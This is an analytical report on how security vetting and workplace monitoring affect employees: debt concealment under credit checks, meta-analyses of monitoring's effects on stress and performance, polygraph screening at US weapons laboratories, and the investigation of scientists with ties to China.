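The closest thing to evidence of changed behaviour is *Written testimony of James S. Rice*, a bureau official's statement to a House subcommittee. Rice relayed stories of servicemembers who paid debts they did not owe to keep them off their credit reports. They gave up a lawful right to dispute a bill because of how it might look, which fits the definition of a chilling effect. Guideline F would have let them contest the debt with documents, but paying a false bill of $300 may well seem easier than explaining it. These are anecdotes, though, and they show people paying too much rather than hiding what they owe. People who keep their debts secret are also unlikely to complain to a federal agency.

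### Does a credit check make hiding pointless?

The sergeant's choice can be set out much like the engineer's decision about therapy. Let *r* be his chance of losing his clearance if he reports the debt, *h* the chance if officials discover it after he has kept quiet, and *d* the chance that they discover it. Hiding is the safer option only if

*d* × *h* < *r*

With invented numbers, let *r* be 2% and *h* be 10%. If his next review is years away and he expects to have repaid the loan by then, he might estimate *d* at 10%. Hiding then carries a 1% risk, half that of reporting. Under continuous credit checks, *d* might be 90%, which raises the risk from hiding to 9%.

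This argument holds only if officials treat people who come forward noticeably better. If *h* were 2.2%, hiding would carry a risk of 1.98% even with a 90% chance of discovery, so he would gain nothing by speaking up. Under the guidelines, adjudicators should consider whether someone volunteered the information, but DCSA's alert counts do not show how much difference volunteering it makes.

Some workers also stay silent because they think they don't need to report what the system will find anyway, a belief ClearanceJobs describes as common. They are mistaken, because the duty to report still applies, but they aren't hiding anything.

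Early discovery can help a debtor. DCSA says it now learns of problems among people with Secret clearances roughly seven years sooner. At 25% annual interest, a $3,000 debt grows to about $3,350 in six months and to about $14,300 in seven years. A sergeant who gets a call at six months can probably fix the problem with a counsellor's help.

Credit checks can't reveal debts that never reach a credit bureau, such as loans from relatives, many payday loans or poker losses. A worker who wants to keep his record clean could borrow or gamble in these ways to make a car payment, and end up with a worse debt that is harder to see.

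Official advice may lead some people to hide money trouble. The Department of War warns that repeated interest-free emergency loans, including those from military aid societies, might point to deeper trouble and count against someone in vetting. That may be a fair inference, but it could lead a worried sergeant to avoid one of the cheapest ways to get through a bad month. Counselling has a smaller drawback. A counsellor can write a letter supporting the sergeant's case, but the standard template includes a line on whether he has been receptive to advice.

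Complaint files can't show whether people do avoid these loans or counsellors; that would take a survey like the ones on mental health. DCSA could provide some evidence on concealment from records it already holds, by publishing how many financial alerts involved debts people had already reported themselves and how late those debts were. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors asked the agency in September 2026 what types of alert it was generating, and that officials said they would keep working on better figures. However, faster credit alerts would lower the share of debts reported in advance even if nobody was hiding anything.

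## What does monitoring do to morale, trust, effort and retention?

Employees under electronic monitoring are somewhat more stressed than other employees and perhaps slightly less satisfied with their jobs, and on average they get little or no more work done. These harms can affect anyone an employer monitors, including people with no illness or debt to hide. However, most of the studies are about productivity monitoring in call centres and laboratories. There is some good evidence on why people react badly to being watched, but hardly any on whether they leave their jobs.

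### How large are the average effects?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, provide most of the evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that monitoring and the outcome are unrelated. The plausible range is in brackets.

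| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19), main tasks only | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Misconduct | Not reported | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

In a group of 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored employees whose satisfaction follows a bell curve, a correlation of −0.10 means that about 46 of the monitored employees would be more satisfied than the typical person in the whole group, compared with 54 of the unmonitored ones. A manager could easily miss a difference that small. With Ravid and colleagues' figure for stress, about 58 of the monitored employees would be more stressed than the typical person, compared with 42 of the others. In a company of 1,000, that difference could mean roughly 150 more people with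 above-typical stress.

Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects could do serious harm over years of daily monitoring. But people may also get used to being monitored, which Ravid and colleagues list as an open question.

The two analyses disagree about performance. Ravid and colleagues' 2020 paper reports a small gain, and an earlier meta-analysis cited by Siegel and colleagues also found a gain, but Siegel and colleagues found none in their own larger collection of performance studies. Even at the top of their plausible range, about 51 in every 100 monitored employees would do better than the typical person, compared with 49 in every 100 of the others. The small gain in the 2020 paper is provisional because the paper is an early version and the final article has a different headline result on performance.

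The result for misconduct may be a concern for employers that monitor people to prevent wrongdoing. It comes from 11 samples with 2,815 people and covers behavior such as working less than agreed, browsing the web on company time and humiliating colleagues. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. However, 10 of the 11 samples came from real workplaces, where an employer may have started monitoring because people were already misbehaving. The studies also relied on reports by the employees or their co-workers, and they provide little evidence about the theft of secrets.

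The effect on stress is similarly uncertain. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories. They think laboratory studies underestimate the harm, which is plausible when the task is as brief and simple as putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, while most of the workplace studies compared people who were already monitored with people who were not. Monitored jobs are often repetitive and closely managed, and could be stressful for those reasons alone. The true effect may therefore lie between the two figures.

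### Purpose, openness and intrusiveness

Staff seem to care a lot about why their employer monitors them. Ravid and colleagues grouped the studies by the reason employees had been given, and compared the monitored employees in each group with people who were not monitored. "Attitudes" here combines several measures, such as satisfaction, commitment and a sense of fairness.

| Stated reason | Attitudes | Task performance | Stress |
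|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.03) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.17) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Safety, legal or administrative needs | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| No reason given | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Training and development | 0.20 (−0.26 to 0.61) | Too few studies | No studies |

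The results for attitudes towards safety monitoring, unexplained monitoring and training are based on three samples each. Siegel and colleagues compared monitoring for performance with monitoring for no stated reason, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether the two differed.

Insider-risk monitoring could fit two rows of this table. It aims to stop theft, which is loss prevention, and monitoring for that purpose was associated with worse attitudes. But it also protects the organisation from harm, which Ravid and colleagues count as safety, and safety monitoring was associated with slightly better attitudes. Staff who think the system protects their work from outsiders may react quite differently from staff who think they are being treated as suspects, even if the software is identical. Stress varied much less with the stated reason for monitoring, so a good explanation may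 improve attitudes without reducing stress.

Ravid and colleagues also compared different versions of monitoring. Employees who knew more about how they were monitored had better attitudes (0.24) and were more satisfied (0.38). The satisfaction figure means that if 100 people worked under an open system and 100 under a secretive one, about 66 of the first group and 34 of the second would be more satisfied than the typical person. This difference is large, but it comes from only four samples. More intrusive monitoring went with worse attitudes (−0.17), a weaker sense of autonomy (−0.22) and lower performance (−0.22). People thought monitoring was fairer when they had some control over how and when it happened (0.26).

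There were too few studies to test whether openness reduces stress, but GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 review of 122 studies, 38 of them about mental health, has some evidence on this. Six studies found that a lack of openness harmed workers' mental health, eight found that constant surveillance did, and two found that workers felt safer when their employer monitored them for safety. Most of the 38 do not appear in any of these counts, so the counts are better evidence of which complaints recur than of how often monitoring does harm.

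Monitoring may also be more unpleasant when it includes feedback on performance. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring's correlation with satisfaction was −0.31 when the system gave feedback and −0.10 when it did not. For stress, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.02. The difference could be due to the setting, because all the no-feedback samples for satisfaction and stress came from laboratories, while most of the feedback samples came from workplaces. If feedback is the cause, security monitoring should be easier to live with, since it rarely gives anyone a score.

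Automation may also matter. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a recent review, cites experimental evidence that surveillance by an algorithm can reduce people's sense of autonomy and provoke more resistance than the same surveillance by a human, especially when it is used to judge them. Continuous vetting combines algorithmic and human surveillance.

### Does control make people do less?

In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Falk and Kosfeld tested whether being controlled makes people do less. One participant played the boss and another the worker. The boss first chose whether to set a minimum number of points that the worker had to give up. The worker then decided how many to give up, and the boss gained more than the worker lost.

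An invented example shows how the minimum can backfire. Suppose each point that a worker gives up is worth two to the boss. When ten workers are free to choose, seven generous ones give 25 points each and three selfish ones give nothing. That makes 175 points, so the boss gets 350. If the boss imposes a minimum of 10, the selfish workers give 10 each. But if the generous ones resent the minimum and cut back to 12, the total falls to 114 and the boss gets only 228. The boss ends up with 122 less because the generous workers cut back by more than the selfish ones add. Economists call the loss from the generous workers a hidden cost of control.

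The boss gains if the generous workers each cut back by no more than about four points. A minimum of 25 would also benefit the boss, since nobody could then give less than the generous workers gave before. A strict control can therefore be better for the boss than no control, while a weak one can be worse.

In the original experiment, most workers did less when the boss imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) reran the weak and medium versions four times, with 476 students. Some workers again did less under control, but the loss was usually smaller than what the boss gained from the others. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the results from different countries as mixed and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how people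 react.

The repeat experiments also suggest that surveys may overstate how much monitoring reduces effort. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues asked their students how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces, the answers were about as negative as in the original study, but the same students had reacted less strongly when playing for money. In a further experiment, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and this time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to react more strongly to control when they have no money at stake. An engineer who says in a survey that vetting would make her work less hard may mean it, yet still work just as hard when her bonus depends on it.

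This experiment is only a rough model of security monitoring, which does not force anyone to work harder. Its most useful lesson is that an employer should weigh what it loses from loyal staff against what it gains from the rest. If 2 people in 1,000 might steal something, even a small loss of goodwill among the other 998 could matter, although a single theft might do far more damage.

### The curtain in the phone factory

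*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) reports a field experiment on giving workers some privacy, at a mobile-phone factory in southern China with about 14,000 employees. Managers had a clear view across the floor and constantly tracked every line's output. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary recruits, and only three senior managers knew who they were. The students found that workers had their own ways of keeping a line moving and worked hard to hide them. One worker explained that an outsider who caught them departing from the official procedure would blame the problem on that, even if it was the solution. The official route could be slow. On one line, managers came to a bottleneck at once, but it took two hours for the right engineer to authorise a repair.

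Bernstein had planned to make the work more visible. When engineers put up a curtain between two lines, a worker said the workers could be much more productive if curtains surrounded the whole line. He tested her idea instead, surrounding two randomly chosen lines with curtains for five months. Each line had day and night crews, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 did not.

Output on the lines behind curtains rose from 216 to 240 working devices an hour, while output on the other lines went from 219 to 218. The curtained lines therefore gained about 25 devices an hour, or 11.5%, relative to the others. Bernstein's estimates that allow for lasting differences between lines are lower, at 15 to 17 an hour, or 7% to 8%. The size of the gain is quite uncertain because only two lines had curtains. His most cautious calculation gives 21 an hour, with a plausible range from about 2 to 40.

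People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in a study. Bernstein could partly rule out this explanation because the night crews believed the curtains were there for the day crews. The night crews' output rose too, from 217 to 242 among those that began the study on nights.

The workers gave three reasons for the improvement and thought them about equally important. They could make small fixes as problems came up, try out an idea before having to explain it to management, and avoid interruptions from outside the line. Many of them also learned their neighbours' jobs so they could move to wherever the line was getting stuck.

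With the curtains up, engineers still followed each line's output on their computers, and workers still called them in for serious faults. The experiment therefore shows the harm of having managers watch how people work, but it is not evidence against recording what they produce. Insider-risk monitoring is closer to the watching that the curtains blocked, because it records how someone works, including which files she opens and where she copies them.

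A factory manager cared whether workers followed the official assembly procedure, but a security analyst reading those records mostly does not care how an engineer tests her code. The risk comes when a new way of working looks suspicious, such as copying a large dataset to a spare machine to test an idea. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014), which covers Bernstein's wider research, reports that people who feel exposed hide anything unusual to avoid explaining it, and sometimes stop experimenting altogether. An engineer who has had to justify copying a dataset may not do it again.

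### When monitoring improves performance

Monitoring can also help people do better, particularly when the employer can measure what it wants. Siegel and colleagues describe a field experiment by Gosnell and colleagues in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a specific target. Captains are highly trained and used to making their own decisions, so they are more comparable to researchers than call-centre staff are. But fuel use is easy to measure, and everyone can agree that using less is good as long as the flight is safe.

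Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, similarly found that call-centre employees handled calls better when they were assessed more often. Its two field studies did not randomly assign people to more or less frequent monitoring, so the difference may reflect good managers assessing their staff more often. Carroll (2006), an early meta-analysis, also found that monitoring combined with feedback was associated with better performance, but Siegel and colleagues' estimate for this combination is only 0.05 and could be zero. If both that estimate and their figures for stress are right, employers who combine monitoring with feedback may improve performance slightly while making their staff noticeably more stressed.

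Monitoring may help by showing staff what their employer thinks is important. *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring*, a paper on remote work, cites an experiment in which people did significantly more of a task when someone monitored it, because they thought the task was more important. It also cites research in which close monitoring made people clearer about their role.

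The same mechanism can do harm when the employer monitors only part of the job. Siegel and colleagues cite research showing that employees concentrate on the work that is monitored and neglect the rest. People GAO interviewed said that some tools miss time spent on research, reading and helping others. Suppose a scientist spends 30 hours a week on work that the software records and 10 on reading and helping colleagues. If she moves 5 of those 10 hours to recorded work, her recorded output rises by a sixth, but she spends half as much time reading and helping. Her employer would see an improvement and might not notice for months that junior staff were getting less help.

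### Trust in managers and between colleagues

Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, found nine studies of monitoring and trust. Trust was lower in five, higher in three and no different in one. The results for commitment to the employer were more one-sided, with nine negative, one positive and four showing no effect. Counting studies gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large one. Their count for job satisfaction favours monitoring by five to three, although Siegel and colleagues' pooled result is negative. The count for trust shows that results vary, but not how much trust an employer should expect to lose.

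In one of the three positive studies, employees' trust was higher when they had full notice of the monitoring and a supportive supervisor. The study of remote workplaces cites similar research, in which staff trusted their leaders more and were more willing to ask for feedback when supervisors monitored them by talking to them about their work. A security office that phones an employee to ask about an alert may therefore do less damage than one that investigates silently for weeks. The 2014 outside review of the American nuclear forces suggested that checks that aren't electronic can also damage trust.

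Monitoring may also affect how colleagues treat one another. GAO reports that some workers feel surveillance discourages solidarity, because organising for better conditions seems risky when their employer might be tracking everything they do. GAO did not measure this effect.

Cleared staff have a duty to report certain problems among their colleagues, which could affect candour more directly. Suppose our engineer has started drinking too much and thinks there is a 5% chance that any one colleague would report her. The risk of being reported rises to about 14% if she tells three colleagues and about 40% if she tells a team of ten. She may decide to tell one friend and hide the problem from everyone else, including the manager who could have reduced her workload.

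Her colleagues have reasons to stay quiet too. A report could leave a friend waiting months for a decision, while the chance that his drinking will ever expose a secret probably seems tiny. The easiest way to avoid this choice is never to ask, because people cannot report what they don't know. A team whose members don't ask might look calm and friendly while they know very little about how the others are coping.

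A duty to report could also have good effects. It gives a worried colleague a clear next step, and it may be easier to raise a concern about a friend when the rules require it. If the security office usually responds by arranging help, one good outcome might persuade a whole team to speak up earlier. Whether earlier help outweighs lost candour probably depends on what happened to the last person reported, but this is a matter of judgement because the studies of electronic monitoring do not test any of these effects.

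### Do people leave?

Neither meta-analysis reports how many people left their jobs because of monitoring, and the closest measure is commitment. Ravid and colleagues put its correlation with monitoring at −0.10, with a plausible range from −0.37 to 0.18. That range is too wide to show whether commitment falls. An employee can also feel less committed and still stay for years because the pay is good or her children like their school.

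Surveys that ask people whether they would quit are a poor substitute for data on how many do. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' results suggest that people react more strongly to control in imaginary situations than in real ones, and leaving a job is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up a few points in a game. A threat to resign is better evidence of how strongly someone objects than of whether they will leave. To estimate how many people leave because of monitoring, an employer could compare payroll records for monitored staff with those for a similar group it did not monitor.

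A rough calculation shows why the effect could be hard to detect. It assumes that monitoring makes people leave only by making them less satisfied, and it uses an invented correlation of −0.2 between satisfaction and leaving. Multiplying that by Siegel and colleagues' correlation of −0.10 between monitoring and satisfaction gives a correlation of 0.02 between monitoring and leaving. If 15% of staff leave each year and half of them are monitored, about 15.7% of the monitored staff would leave, compared with 14.3% of the rest. An employer with 1,000 monitored staff would lose about 14 extra people a year. A study would need about 10,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year.

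Fourteen departures could still do a lot of damage, depending on who left. Staff with the best outside offers can leave most easily, and their work may also be the hardest to replace. An average turnover figure would count the loss of a lead scientist the same as the loss of a new recruit.

The effect on retention also depends on whether people can escape the monitoring by changing jobs. If one company installs an intrusive system, its engineers may be able to move to a rival that has not. A clearance holder who dislikes continuous vetting can avoid it only by giving up cleared work, because every job that needs a clearance has it. Unresolved alerts can also keep people where they are, as MANTECH's head of security told the advisory committee. A contractor could therefore see its turnover fall after enrolment and wrongly conclude that its staff are content.

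No published figures appear to compare how many cleared workers left before and after they were enrolled in continuous vetting. The data must exist, because contractors know when people resign and DCSA knows when it enrolled them. So many contractor staff are enrolled that even a difference of one percentage point should be detectable, provided some groups were enrolled well before others. Researchers would have to separate people who moved to another cleared job from those who left cleared work, since only the second group is no longer subject to the checks. They would also have to exclude people who left because they lost their clearance.

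### Would skilled researchers react in the same way?

Much of this evidence comes from people whose work is very different from research. The participants in Siegel and colleagues' samples were about 29 years old on average, and many were students or clerical workers. Half of their studies date from 2009 or earlier. Siegel and colleagues do not think the results apply to every occupation, and they call for research on professions not yet studied.

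Monitoring may work less well when the task is hard. Kalischko and Riedl list seven studies in which difficult tasks made the effect on performance less favourable, and two in which they made the effect on stress worse. Research is also very difficult, but a task that is hard for a student in a laboratory may, unlike most research, have a known answer and take less than an hour. These studies are a reason to doubt that monitoring would make scientists more productive, but they can't show how much harm it would do.

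Stress seems the most likely of the average effects to carry over to insider-risk monitoring, because it appeared whether or not the employer was trying to measure performance. Reading people's emails would count as highly intrusive in Ravid and colleagues' scheme, although they found few studies of monitoring that intrusive. Continuous vetting should cause less day-to-day stress because people seldom notice it, but an average across many ordinary days would miss most of the fear that an alert can cause.

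Other findings should matter less. A security system normally sets no targets, so it gives researchers no reason to neglect reading in favour of work that improves their numbers. This holds only while the records stay with the security team. Seven of the people GAO interviewed said that employers may use surveillance tools for purposes other than the original one. Trade association representatives told GAO that most of the tools were designed for safety and security and could be poor at measuring productivity. If a manager uses login times from a security log in annual reviews, the researchers it covers are also under productivity monitoring, with a tool that wasn't designed to judge their work.

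## What happened to research when institutions began vetting their scientists?

The most direct evidence on scientists comes from two American crackdowns on suspected Chinese spying. After the first, in 1999, staff and official reviewers at the nuclear weapons laboratories said that morale was low and that the laboratories had lost recruits, but nobody appears to have measured the effect on research. After the second began in 2018, life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published almost as many papers as before, but their work received about 10% fewer citations than expected from the records of similar scientists. Both times, the new checks came with prosecutions and suspicion of people of Chinese descent, so vetting probably caused only part of the harm.

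### The weapons laboratories after the Wen Ho Lee case

In 1998 intelligence evidence suggested that China had stolen secrets from the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* recounts that the laboratory fired him in March 1999, while news reports were calling him a Chinese spy, and that he was jailed without bail that December. Prosecutors brought 59 charges over his handling of classified information, none of them for espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one. The judge apologised to him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the suspected thefts.

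The department had until then used the polygraph, or lie detector, only to investigate particular incidents. The machine records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions, and an examiner looks for unusually strong reactions. In March 1999 the department began using it to screen staff who were not under suspicion, asking about such things as espionage, sabotage, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* shows how often the planned scale changed:

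| Date | Decision or proposal | Staff covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening | About 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes an expansion | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress orders a larger one | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | The Energy Secretary says fewer would do | 800 |
| 2003 | Potential total under the rules then in force | Over 20,000 |
| October 2006 | The department stops screening without a specific cause, apart from some random tests | 2,000 to 2,500 |

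In the spring of 1999, Asian American staff were already complaining about their treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Scare Taints Labs’ Atmosphere, Asian Americans Say* reported snide remarks and ambiguous warnings, and an engineer at Sandia, another of the laboratories, described "a lot of fear". Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set up a task force, whose findings appear in the Department of Energy's *Richardson Releases Task Force Against Racial Profiling Report* (2000). Employees told the task force that others questioned their loyalty because of their race, and some thought they had missed out on promotions and good assignments as a result. Staff at every level were anxious about how the security rules applied to foreigners and naturalised citizens. The task force also heard that the atmosphere was making it harder to recruit and keep good people of all ethnic groups.

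Later inquiries did not settle whether managers had discriminated. The Los Angeles Times' *Abraham Vows Zero Tolerance for Bias* reported that the department's internal watchdog found no evidence for claims that four Asian American workers had been treated unfairly. GAO found in 2002 that the laboratories generally promoted minority staff into management at at least 80% of the rate for white men, but it lacked the data to compare hiring. Neither inquiry measured how many people had left or decided not to apply.

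Before the Lee case, about half of the ten finalists for Los Alamos's top postdoctoral fellowships would have been ethnic Chinese, according to an extract from a book by Iris Chang published by Seton Hall University. In February 2000, no Chinese graduate students applied. This was only one year's competition. Chang attributes the result to an unofficial boycott, with students warning one another about a glass ceiling and about what had happened to Lee. The warning she quotes does not mention polygraphs. Two scholarly organisations called for a boycott only later, in March and May of that year.

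According to another extract from the book at Seton Hall University, the security scandal over warheads also drove several world-class Chinese scientists away from Los Alamos. One was an expert on proteins that might help to explain Alzheimer's disease.

The polygraph provoked a broader objection. A panel that reviewed the laboratories for the House intelligence committee in 2000 found that many staff had a "very negative" attitude to it. Scientists in particular distrusted it because it was much less precise than the techniques they used at work. The panel still considered the polygraph essential to catching spies. Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) reported that talented scientists of all backgrounds were citing the tests, along with Lee's treatment, as reasons not to work for the government.

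### What the Commission on Science and Security found

In October 2000 Richardson asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a 19-member commission on how the department could protect secrets without damaging its science. By then there had been a second scandal at Los Alamos. Two hard drives of classified weapons data had disappeared, then turned up more than a month later in an area that investigators had already searched twice.

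In *Science and Security at Risk*, his own account in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hamre writes that the department responded to both scandals with security measures at all its laboratories, including those that did no classified work, and that this contributed to a decline in morale, especially at the three weapons laboratories. Security staff had come to believe scientists would protect secrets only if they had detailed rules to follow. Scientists thought security staff cared more about showing that people had followed the rules than about protecting secrets. The 2014 reviewers of the nuclear forces said much the same of inspectors in those forces.

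Scientists and security staff agreed on more than this suggests. The Commission on Science and Security found no scientist who thought protecting national security information was unimportant, and no one in security who thought scientists should stop talking to outside colleagues. They disagreed about which information needed protection, and how much. The commission therefore recommended concentrating security on the most sensitive work. Hamre compared this work to a few islands in an ocean of open science, and warned that trying to guard the whole ocean would leave the islands poorly protected.

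The commission did not object to checks on people with access. Hamre thought open, unobtrusive and selective checks could improve security without demoralising staff. The commission recommended using polygraphs mainly to investigate specific suspicions and only sparingly for screening. The American Institute of Physics reported in 2002 that the department had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations.

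Besides vetting, the commission blamed outdated security tools, weak computer security and confused management, which Hamre says existed before the scandals. Its findings explain well why scientists and security staff stopped trusting each other. But they do not include counts of resignations or unfinished projects, so they give little idea of how much research the laboratories lost.

### Why an accurate test can still flag mostly innocent people

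Testing thousands of scientists for espionage also poses a mathematical problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the Department of Energy, describes a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90% of the time. The council thought real screening would be less accurate.

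An examiner has to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing, and the council worked out the results for a strict threshold and a lenient one.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

Under the strict threshold, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags 16% of the innocent. Because innocent people outnumber spies by 999 to 1, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. Under the lenient threshold, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass.

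The same calculation works for any screening method. Let *s* be the share of spies the test catches, *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, and *b* the share of all employees who are spies. The number of innocent people flagged for each spy caught is

*f* × (1 − *b*) / (*s* × *b*)

With the strict threshold, the test flags about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches (0.16 × 0.999 / (0.8 × 0.001)). If the police gave the same test to a group of suspects, half of whom were guilty, it would flag one innocent person for every five guilty ones. The same test could therefore seem reliable to a detective and unreliable to a laboratory director. Better technology helps less than one might expect, because a test that wrongly flagged half as many innocent people would still flag about 100 for each spy it caught.

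Passing the test also proves little. An employee's chance of being a spy is 1 in 1,000 before the test and 1 in 1,245 after passing under the lenient threshold. The National Research Council was concerned that officials in several agencies treated a pass as clearing someone and might relax other precautions as a result.

Agencies have had trouble with both lenient and strict polygraph thresholds. The Defense Department reported significant reactions or substantive information from only about 3% of 8,784 tests, which suggests a lenient threshold that would miss most spies. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers involved effectively suspended, sometimes for years. A commission on FBI security said this had "a devastating effect on morale".

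Some innocent people may be more likely than others to fail the test. The council cited evidence that truthful people can react as examiners expect liars to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe them guilty. If so, an honest Chinese American physicist at Los Alamos in 1999 had more reason than most of her colleagues to fear the test.

The calculation also applies to continuous vetting. At the late-2025 rate of new actionable alerts, 10,000 cleared staff would produce about 450 a year. Even if each of the ten spies set one off, about 440 alerts would have nothing to do with spying. Unlike an innocent person's failed polygraph, many of these would be accurate reports of debts or arrests, but they would still do harm if a manager treated any alert as a sign of disloyalty.

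The best argument for polygraph screening is that it may improve security even if it catches few people. The council thought screening probably deterred some security violations, discouraged some poor applicants and led others to confess, because people believe the test works. But the council found hardly any research on deterrence, and there seems to be no public count of how many spies the department's screening has caught. The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees, and recommended that any agency still using it treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further.

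The department eventually accepted much of this, and its 2006 rule cut the number of staff who might be tested by about 90%. False alarms should fall by a similar proportion, but an innocent person who takes the test is as likely to fail it as before.

### The scrutiny of researchers with ties to China

The second crackdown took place mostly at universities. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit.

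NIH mostly followed up allegations that particular scientists had failed to disclose foreign jobs, grants or awards, by contacting their universities, rather than vetting scientists continuously. *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023) reports that universities which had praised Chinese-born staff for working with colleagues in China began investigating them once NIH's emails arrived, so a scientist could come under suspicion for a relationship her employer had encouraged.

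Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. The best known was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT who was arrested in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later the government dropped all the charges against him, and in February 2022 it formally ended the China Initiative.

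### What the checks found

NIH found a good deal of undisclosed foreign support. By June 2026 it had contacted institutions about 273 cases, a total that follows from the percentages in the agency's latest figures (NIH (2026)). It had barred 179 of the scientists from working on its grants, and 26 cases were still open. An earlier edition from NIH gives more detail on the first 271:

| Finding or outcome | Cases | Share |
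|---|---|---|
| Any serious violation | 237 | 87.5% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 198 | 73.1% |
| Undisclosed award from a foreign talent programme | 140 | 51.7% |
| No violation found | 8 | 3.0% |
| Scientist dismissed or resigned | 121 | 44.6% |

The Daily Northwestern (2025) reports that about 90% of the cases involved China. The National Science Foundation, which funds research outside medicine, also suspended 24 grants and ended 16 after investigating foreign ties.

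NIH's rate of serious violations looks far better than the polygraph's because NIH usually had a specific lead, and because undisclosed grants are much more common than spying. A funder has good reasons to look for undisclosed grants. Lauer (2021), in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, explains that scientists' misstatements had led NIH to make ill-informed funding decisions and, in some cases, to pay for work that duplicated other projects. Vogel (2023), in *Scientists as spies*, describes the prosecution of a professor named Zheng, who held $4.1 million in NIH grants without disclosing that he belonged to a Chinese talent programme. The government alleged that he had used the programme to transfer knowledge from his NIH work to a university in Guangzhou.

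The checks found much less evidence of stolen secrets. The agency's deputy director for outside research told Congress in 2024 that its work had led to three criminal convictions and two civil settlements (NIH, 2024). Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had found very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had gone to China prematurely. The investigations may have persuaded other scientists to disclose more or to turn down secret payments, but no one seems to have estimated how many.

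Scientists with ties to China had better grounds for fear than most clearance holders who see a therapist. NIH funds about 40,000 lead investigators, and 121 lost their jobs, or about one in 330. But the risk was concentrated among those with ties to China. If, for illustration, 4,000 investigators had substantial ties to China and accounted for 90% of the job losses, about 109 of them, or 2.7%, would have lost their jobs. That is more than 20 times the one-in-800 rate for clearance decisions on psychological grounds alone. The risk was much smaller for scientists who had disclosed everything and made no mistakes on their forms.

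### What Chinese American scientists said

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of all respondents, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, although 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

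These percentages are probably too high. The sample was not random, and the survey was run for an advocacy group formed in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond and some may have exaggerated. Other surveys found similar results, including one at the University of Michigan in which 64% did not feel safe, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Study Finds Racial Profiling of Scientists of Chinese Descent*. This agreement is only modestly reassuring, since the other surveys could have attracted the same kinds of people.

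Of the 445 scientists who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that working with Chinese colleagues would bring them under suspicion. This is a clear chilling effect, because most of these scientists intended to avoid grants for fear of how an investigator might read their paperwork.

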